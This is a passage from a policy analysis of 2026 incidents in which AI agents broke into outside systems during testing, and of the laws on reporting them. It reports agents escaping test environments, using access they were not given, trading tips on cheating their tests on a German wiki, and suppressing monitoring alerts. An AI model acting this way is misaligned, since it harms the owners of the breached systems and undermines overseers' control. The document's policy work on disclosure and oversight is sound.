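Google said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It did so after the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, approached it. Google said it had contacted the three companies, but Sabin does not say when. If Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular in late July, it kept them from the public for about seven weeks.

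On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions during its tests (Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). The institute had less to lose from publishing this than the developers did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access.

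### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, during a review of past test and training runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

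The email was fairly candid. In it, OpenAI described what the model had done, reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI had told the public five days earlier that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies", so it could surely have found a better address. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it.

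The break-in was public by September 24, when Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologized. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had waited to finish its investigation so that it could tell the agencies everything at once, but conceded that it should have shared its early results with them sooner.

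### The German wiki

The case closest to concealment did less damage than the others. For roughly two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and Nolan reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out.

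OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on September 5, after Reuters had reported it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

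OpenAI told one regulator, the European Commission, about the wiki. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI was keeping the matter from the public but not from the authorities. If it arrived afterwards, journalists may have prompted it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office. U.S. Representative Pat Ryan said that after that attack he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

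*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more traces that soon turned up, on a chemistry site built by a high school teacher and a public crime-statistics site run by the FBI. The agents had permission to browse the web, and much of what they did was closer to vandalism than to a break-in. Many reporting rules might not count it as an incident.

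### How long each disclosure took

In the table, "discovery" means the earliest date on which the developer is known to have recognized the incident.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to public disclosure | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: first three | Up to 4 months | 3 days; one organization still not reached by July 30 | 6 days | Anthropic |
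| Anthropic: fourth | 6 to 8 months | By September 9 | 1 to 6 weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 55 days | 29 days | About 6 weeks | Apparently the Australian government |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Google: three companies | 2 to 3 months, if Irregular's notice was the first Google heard | Unclear | About 7 weeks on the same assumption | The Wall Street Journal |
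| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | At most about 5 weeks, if Meta learned from Irregular | Unclear; CNN reported it in August |

Where the dates are precise enough to compare, most of the delay between an incident and its disclosure usually comes before the developer discovers it. Australia heard about the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI seems not to have known about it for about the first two-thirds of that time. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the remaining 29 days.

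Slow discovery is not evidence of concealment, but the companies are partly to blame for it. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, so it could have found the earlier ones months sooner by routinely checking its test records. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in records it already had. Neither company had a strong reason to search until July, and anything a search found could only embarrass it.

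### How the companies explained the delays

OpenAI said it delayed disclosing the Australian incident because it wanted to finish investigating first. That reason has some merit. Anthropic published within a week, and its account missed an incident and described its models too favorably, which Anthropic blamed on haste. But the error did little harm, because the company corrected it six weeks later. OpenAI had also shown in July that it could publish preliminary findings a day after discovery and add the rest later. It doesn't seem to have had a good reason to treat Australia differently. The only apparent difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public in the July case, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing.

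OpenAI, commenting on the wiki incident, correctly said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears during training and testing, and it promised to publish its own framework. But a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been filling the site with messages. A spokesperson said that the review of the other sites was still under way and that OpenAI was prioritizing cases by their impact on third parties (IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This is a sensible way to run an investigation, but it means that minor cases are disclosed last or not at all.

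Google explained that it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment. It called it "mistaken identity" because the model had taken real companies for part of the exercise and stopped when it realized its error, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). However Google classified the episode, the model had still got into three companies' systems. In July, Anthropic had said much the same about its own incidents but published them anyway, and by the time Google gave its explanation, Anthropic had looked more closely and changed its mind. Gemini may have behaved better than Claude did, but outsiders can't judge that if the developer's own classification decides whether they hear about the incident.

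OpenAI executives reasoned similarly in an older case. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a human hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, a far longer delay than followed the discovery of any of the 2026 incidents.

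None of these explanations mentions harm to the AI industry as a whole. I would not expect a press statement to mention it, and there are no internal messages here like those that made the Cruise case so informative. The closest evidence is the Reuters account of the wiki, but the worry there was about the fallout for OpenAI.

### Did the first disclosure make later ones easier?

One disclosure led to others. OpenAI's statement of July 21 prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular alerted the other developers it worked for. Without OpenAI's statement, Anthropic might still not have found the incidents in its test records.

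It is harder to tell whether the first disclosure also made companies more willing to publish, but the earlier model shows how it could have. Suppose the public has already adjusted to one story about escaped agents, so the chance that another honest report shuts down the industry falls from 10% to 2%, while the chance that a discovered cover-up does so stays at 10%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a firm does better to report once the chance of discovery exceeds 27%, down from 98%.

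Anthropic published its July post nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which let it compare itself favorably with OpenAI. The post lists several ways in which the two companies' incidents differed, including that Anthropic had found its own through an internal review. Some observers suspected marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the September post, which added an incident and made Anthropic's most capable models look worse.

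Google does not fit this pattern. By August, three competitors had disclosed similar incidents, and Google could have blamed the same contractor, but it disclosed only after a newspaper contacted it. It may have thought that nobody would ask. Delay may also lead to further delay, because a company that discloses after six weeks has to explain why it waited.

OpenAI's first disclosure may have made its next one harder. If Reuters is right about the wiki, executives already dealing with one scandal did not want to start another. The precedent seems to have helped the company that disclosed second more than it helped OpenAI, which had more to disclose.

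### Underreporting or candor

Outsiders played a large part in making these incidents public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research group on AI governance, credits independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators alongside the developers, and cites this as a sign of gaps in the existing rules. Anthropic's incidents are the only ones in the table that the developer clearly disclosed first. The wiki and Gemini cases might have stayed secret if journalists had not asked about them.

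However, the companies also published much that nobody could have forced them to disclose. OpenAI reported missing warnings in May and June that no outsider knew about and that make the company look careless. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic had to notify them so that they could repair their systems, but Google's case suggests that a developer can do this without the public learning of it for weeks. It was at best unclear whether the law required any of these reports, so the companies probably expected disclosure to harm them less than exposure by others.

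On August 21, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against the state's AI safety law the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports one expert's view that such rules could also hold back competitors with less money. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in at least nine days before the request, and Australia did not hear of it until almost three weeks after the request.

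The record fits selective disclosure better than it fits either reading alone. OpenAI quickly disclosed the attack that its victim had already announced, and eventually gave a thorough account of it, but was slow to disclose the two incidents that, as far as it knew, no outsider had traced to it. The earlier model predicts roughly this behavior from a firm that weighs the chance of discovery, whether or not it fears for its industry. Anthropic is the exception, although it too found its fourth incident only while preparing records for an outside inquiry. The record covers only four companies during one summer of unusual public attention, which is not much to generalize from.

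### Incidents that nobody noticed

Every incident in the table left evidence that someone eventually found. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruders, and the German wiki kept a public history of its edits. The organizations that Anthropic's models entered learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic looked for them and told the organizations. If a developer did not look for such incidents, or found them and kept quiet, they would be missing from the table.

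Anthropic's two searches give a rough idea of how easily a company can miss incidents even when it is willing to look for them. The first search found three of the four incidents now known, and the second found all four. From these results, the list-matching formula would estimate a total of four. But the same company ran both searches, and both relied on AI models to pick out suspicious records, so an incident that the first search missed could well have escaped the second too. METR's inquiry may find more incidents, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI was still working through its own records in September, starting with the most serious cases.

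## Which reporting rules carry over to frontier AI

California and the European Union had incident-reporting laws in force when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. California concluded that its law did not cover the most serious attack, and lawyers still disagree about whether the European law did. Reporting rules that worked for cars, aircraft and factories could close some of these gaps, but most of those rules rely on someone outside the company noticing that something went wrong.

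### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
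- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the developer discovers an imminent danger to life, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

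SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but its fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies have probably become frontier developers since then with newer models.

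California exempts the reports from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year. The law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

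New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a 72-hour reporting deadline and take effect in 2027. Both follow California's approach, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. A shorter deadline will not affect events that fall outside the definition of a reportable incident.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

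A code of practice turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Companies that sign it have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Those that don't sign must comply in some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

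In the earlier model, the two fines give firms very different incentives to report. If, as before, an honest report costs a firm $10 million, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million makes reporting the better choice only when the chance of discovery is at least 91%, or 99% if the firm also fears a shutdown of the industry (with L = 1,000 and q = r = 0.1). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, which lowers those thresholds to about 2% and 15%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the European fine could still outweigh a manager's fear for the industry if the law applies to the incident.

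### The federal position

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to report this kind of incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine incident reporting with transparency requirements, independent audits and emergency powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of an earlier bill, GAAIA, which would have broadly overridden state AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act would override them only for three specific functions.

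If incident reporting is one of those functions, the federal definition of an incident will matter more than any deadline, because states could not broaden a narrow one. SB 53 already offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

Securities law requires disclosure of only some AI incidents. Since 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule covers only incidents that put a company's own systems or data at risk. If a developer's agent breaks into somebody else's database, the developer may not have to report it unless the break-in also endangers its own systems. The rule doesn't apply to privately owned developers.

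The remaining reporting arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their work on safety, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Neither that agreement nor the White House accord of the same month could create a statutory duty to report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies were using that agreement.

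Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman with questions about the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Such letters can produce useful answers, but lawmakers can only ask about incidents they already know about.

### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

OpenAI lost control of about 700 agents in July, which sounds like SB 53's third category. But nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Whether the fourth category applies is more debatable. The agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not whether they would deceive the company. However, escaping a test environment does not necessarily involve deception, and the escape would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's officials said the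 attack fell below the threshold, which seems a reasonable reading of the law's wording.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor made a mistake by choosing the narrower version, Pho reports. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm never happened. A developer could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have declined to report just because nobody was injured.

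SB 53 was also designed for incidents involving deployed AI. Its legislative findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

Lawyers in Europe disagree on the same issue. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this but may not cover future incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. An earlier article from August, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), notes that Europe's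 rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This is reasonable for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but less so when the model breaks into another company's servers, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model has been released. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and lawyers may dispute whether an accidental escape counts as such a test.

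The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's October article, the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. The office's questions cover external evaluation, monitoring of model use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

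OpenAI reported much less to Europe about its other incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

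Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German wiki incident. That conflicts with the account that the Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report. The earlier confirmation may have referred to an informal notice or to the Hugging Face report. In either case, OpenAI seems to have read "serious incident" narrowly and reported only the worst incident. This may well have been lawful, since Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

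### What California's lawsuit does to the incentive to disclose

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring during training and testing. It had good reason to want a common rule, because it had already been harmed by disclosing its own incident while Google had disclosed nothing. A rule that applied to everyone would have forced its rivals to look for similar incidents too.

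California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, so it does not depend on SB 53's threshold, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The investigation revealed far more incidents than mandatory reporting had. California Attorney General Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

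That gap alone is not evidence of concealment, because "losing control" could mean anything from a stray wiki edit to a break-in, and OpenAI was still working through its records in September. But California Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

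Other developers may wrongly conclude from the suit that they should disclose less. One of its main allegations is that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and the public knew about those signs only because OpenAI had described them in its August report. Bonta also cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise against publishing anything similar.

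Such a suit can discourage reporting or encourage it, and the earlier model can separate the two effects. With no shared risk, a reporting cost of 10 and a concealment penalty of 2, the firm does better to report if the chance of discovery is at least 83%. If the threat of a lawsuit adds 5 to the cost of every incident that becomes known, whether or not the firm reported it, the threshold rises to 88%. If it adds 5 only when the firm hid the incident, the threshold falls to 59%. California's suit adds some of each cost, because it targets OpenAI's testing practices as well as its misleading statements.

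Subpoenas also make a concealed incident more likely to be discovered, which gives developers more reason to report it. But the state opened its investigation only after the Hugging Face attack was public. A developer with no known incidents has less reason to expect a subpoena.

OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Google disclosed much less and is not a defendant. But OpenAI's attack was also by far the largest known, so the case can't show whether California punishes candor or just the worst incident.

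The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted only the 53 undisclosed incidents, the total would be $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or everyone who relied on one. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged violations, which may worry the company more.

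### When the logs are the only witness

A car crash on a public street usually leaves evidence that outsiders can find, but an AI incident may leave only the developer's own logs. In the earlier model, a lower chance of discovery means the regulator needs much larger penalties. Suppose a firm would lose $10 million by reporting and has no fear for its industry. If it expects outsiders to discover four in five hidden street crashes, a penalty of $2.5 million is enough to make it report one. If it expects them to discover only one in ten incidents on its own servers, the penalty has to be $90 million. NHTSA's fines would therefore be less effective in an AI law. A regulator has to raise the chance of discovery, and most of the features that worked in other industries do that in some way.

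The table shows how far the California and European rules already include those features. The European column includes the code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

| Feature | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | No; mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Partly; the code has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Duty triggered by unverified notice | No; runs from discovery of a critical safety incident | No; runs from awareness that the model was involved |
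| Several reporters per event | The public may report, but only developers must | Channels for complaints and downstream companies, but only the provider must report |
| Preserved logs | No general duty | Incident documentation for at least five years |
| Independent checks | No compulsory audit | AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| Publication | Yearly anonymized summary | No routine publication of reports |
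| Protection for reporters | Some employees; no safe harbor for companies | Whistleblower tool; a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

In a September 2026 policy brief, GovAI recommends seven changes that would fill many of these gaps. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment two months later, focus on how California should implement its existing law. The two proposals are not fully independent, because two of the Carnegie writers work at GovAI, and one of those two, Kevin Wei, also co-wrote the review of nine industries with Heim.

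### Thresholds that a developer can't argue with

Lowering the reporting threshold should transfer well and is probably the most urgent change. GovAI recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Internal use matters because companies run their most capable models on their own systems before selling access to them. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

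A rule that simply required reports of "near misses" would repeat the mistake of California's disengagement reports, which let each company decide what counted. NHTSA's order works better because an air bag either deployed or didn't. A comparable list for AI might include these events:

- An agent uses credentials that nobody authorized it to use.
- An agent gains access to a computer system outside its test environment without the owner's permission.
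- An agent disables or alters the software that monitors it.

Each of these would count whether or not the model "believed" it was in a simulation, so Google's description of its case as mistaken identity would not have affected the duty to report. Companies could still dispute borderline cases, such as whether an agent had permission to read a public web page, but they would have less to argue about than under a definition that depends on "materially increased" risk.

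If developers had to report only confirmed events, regulators would be unlikely to be overwhelmed by trivial reports, which is the usual objection. Even if ten developers each filed 80 reports a year, the total would be about an eighth of the roughly 6,500 that NHTSA expects on self-driving cars and Level 2 systems. But AI reports may take much longer to understand, and California's emergency office is not a specialist AI regulator. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues therefore treat how to triage incident information as one of the state's main decisions. One option is a division like NHTSA's between five-day and monthly reports. A break-in at another company could require a report within days, while an escape that stayed inside the developer's network could go into a periodic list.

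Overload is a much more serious problem for a duty triggered by unverified notice, like NHTSA's. People don't allege crashes very often, but automated monitoring of AI agents can produce enormous numbers of alerts, most of them presumably false. If every alert started a reporting deadline, a developer could comply by forwarding all of them, and the regulator would learn very little. Worse, the developer could monitor less so that it had fewer alerts to report.

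The rule could still work for notices that come from people. An email from a company whose server has been attacked resembles an allegation of a crash, as does a warning from a contractor or employee who has looked at an alert and escalated it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test. A deadline running from that day might have brought in the regulator before the attack, but only if the law also covered events that had not yet harmed anyone.

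Neither change would help with incidents a developer never looks for. The law would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring, as OpenAI suggested to California. Otherwise, a stricter duty to report gives a company another reason not to look, the problem Arlen identified.

### Who else could report

A rule requiring several companies to report the same incident carries over to frontier AI only where more than one company knows about the incident. In the 2026 tests, the contractor Irregular knew about incidents at several developers and alerted them in late July. If the law had also required Irregular to tell a regulator, Google could not have controlled when the authorities learned about its case. Outside evaluators and cloud providers could have similar duties, although a cloud provider may see only encrypted traffic and have little to report.

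A contractor that reports a client may lose it, and frontier AI has few other clients to replace it. The staffing agency that told OSHA about a lost finger, as the law required, could find other factories to supply. A firm that tests frontier models might lose a large share of its business if one developer dropped it. Requiring contractors to report would help, since a developer could hardly blame them for obeying the law, but the developer could still quietly prefer contractors with less access to its systems.

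Victims are the obvious second source of incident reports, and both California and the EU give them a way to report. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

The victim of an AI agent may not know which company developed it. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it could not name the attacker. Robotaxis display their company's name, but an agent that has stolen a password looks much like any other intruder. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers.

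Each agent's traffic could carry an identifier that its developer keeps on file. This would probably fail for an agent that can hide its tracks or that attacks through someone else's server. It should work better for careless agents, such as those on the German wiki, where many account names pointed to OpenAI.

### Preserving the logs and checking them

Keeping records is easier for AI developers than for carmakers, because a crash may destroy a carmaker's evidence. It is also more important, because the records may be the only evidence of an AI incident. Anthropic found its January incident months later only because it still had the records of the test. Nobody would have found the incident if the company had deleted its logs after six months.

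Under the EU's code, signatories must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this helps only after a company has recognized an incident. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which could include ordinary records containing evidence of an incident no one noticed. A developer could keep these logs on its own servers and deposit a short digital fingerprint of them with the regulator, so that any later change would be detectable. This would limit the risk of leaks, but it would not stop a company from failing to record something.

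Independent checks have the strongest evidence behind them, but the version that worked in Gujarat would need to change for AI. Checking a random sample worked there because false readings were common, but AI incidents are rare. If a developer's records contained three incidents, each in a different test run, an inspector who read a random 20% of the runs would have only a 49% chance of finding any of them. With a random 1%, the chance would be 3%. An inspector would do better to search all the records, with tools the developer had not chosen, for particular signs of trouble, such as connections to outside computers.

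The other parts of the Gujarat reform, random assignment and central payment, would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check, but they fit frontier AI poorly because they depend on a supply of interchangeable auditors. Few organizations can investigate a frontier model, and there are few developers to investigate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its network of outside evaluators. Their own report illustrates how small this field is. Since working on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and a third person has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

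In the meantime, a regulator could at least decide what an investigation covers. OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry into Hugging Face covered, and those dates excluded a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The FRONTIER Act's audits might serve a similar purpose, depending on who picks the auditors and whether they can see raw logs.

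GovAI also proposes that developers make plans to fix what went wrong, and that someone check that they do. OpenAI's decision to resume testing days before the attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for this. OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server, but reporting this to a regulator that day would have achieved little if the regulator had only filed the report.

### Publishing reports without publishing an attack manual

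NHTSA releases its crash data every month. A regulator can't publish every frontier AI incident report this way because, unlike a description of a car crash, an accurate account of how an agent broke into a system may help someone else do the same. Reports could also reveal details of a model or its developer's defenses, and a regulator's collection of them would be an attractive target for hackers.

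This is a good reason to delay publication or leave out technical details, but a weaker reason to keep the existence of an incident secret. Once the victim had repaired the flaw, a regulator could publish the date, the developer, the kind of system affected and the harm. Security researchers already handle newly discovered software flaws roughly this way.

California's yearly summary is unlikely to satisfy anyone who wants to check a company's account of an incident. If it covers only a handful of developers, it may not protect their identities either. If only one company is above SB 53's revenue limit, as seemed to be the case in early 2026, a sentence about "a large frontier developer" identifies OpenAI. The office could avoid this by writing more vaguely, but the summary would then be of little use. Danish aviation was able to publish anonymized reports because it had thousands of them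 from many pilots and controllers.

Confidentiality may make it easier for a firm that fears a backlash against its industry to report incidents honestly. But the confidentiality rules in California's SB 53 also hide whether a company has complied. For example, the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI has filed any reports under the law.

Other developers need information about an incident before anyone else does, and sharing it with them doesn't require full publication. GovAI wants regulators to make sure that lessons reach the whole industry. The agreement between Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might have provided a channel for sharing them, but in the summer of 2026 it was OpenAI's public statement that led Anthropic to check its own tests.

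### Protection for employees and companies

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

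SB 53's whistleblower protection has the same weakness as the rest of the law, because it depends on a high threshold. An OpenAI employee worried about the German wiki would have struggled to describe it as a catastrophic risk, and if the incident wasn't reportable, the company's silence didn't violate the reporting rule. Employees who took that story to journalists were outside SB 53's protected channels. The protection also doesn't cover contractors, although they built and ran some of the tests that went wrong. California's general whistleblower law may help employees who report other legal violations. Lowering the reporting threshold would automatically protect more people, because it would be illegal to conceal more kinds of incidents.

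The Danish model of protecting people from punishment for their own mistakes should transfer fairly well to frontier AI. The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the June alert made an error of judgment, and they know best why continuing seemed reasonable. They are less likely to explain this fully if they could lose their jobs for it.

Protecting the company is harder to justify. The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbors that shield developers from liability arising from their reports. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements first. The California lawsuit strengthens the case for them, because developers can now see that a candid account may end up in a complaint. In Europe, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out, but investigators may still follow the leads it contains.

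A broad safe harbor could excuse negligence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the first escapes in late May, continued the tests unchanged and then attacked Hugging Face in July. A law that shielded it from all consequences because of the May report would excuse it for continuing the tests. The US aviation system avoids this by excluding accidents and crimes, and by withdrawing the benefit from people with a recent violation. An AI safe harbor could similarly waive fines for an event that a company reports promptly, but not for later harm caused by its failure to act.

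*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. This would help with companies that have too little capital for a fine to deter them, since the authority would already hold the money. It would have less effect on a developer with tens of billions of dollars, unless the bond were enormous.

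California can't offer a complete safe harbor by itself. It could waive its own fines, but the EU, other states and many private plaintiffs could still use what a company disclosed against it. A federal law could bind the states and limit private lawsuits, but it couldn't bind European regulators. Congress could offer developers this protection in exchange for a low reporting threshold and independent access to their logs.
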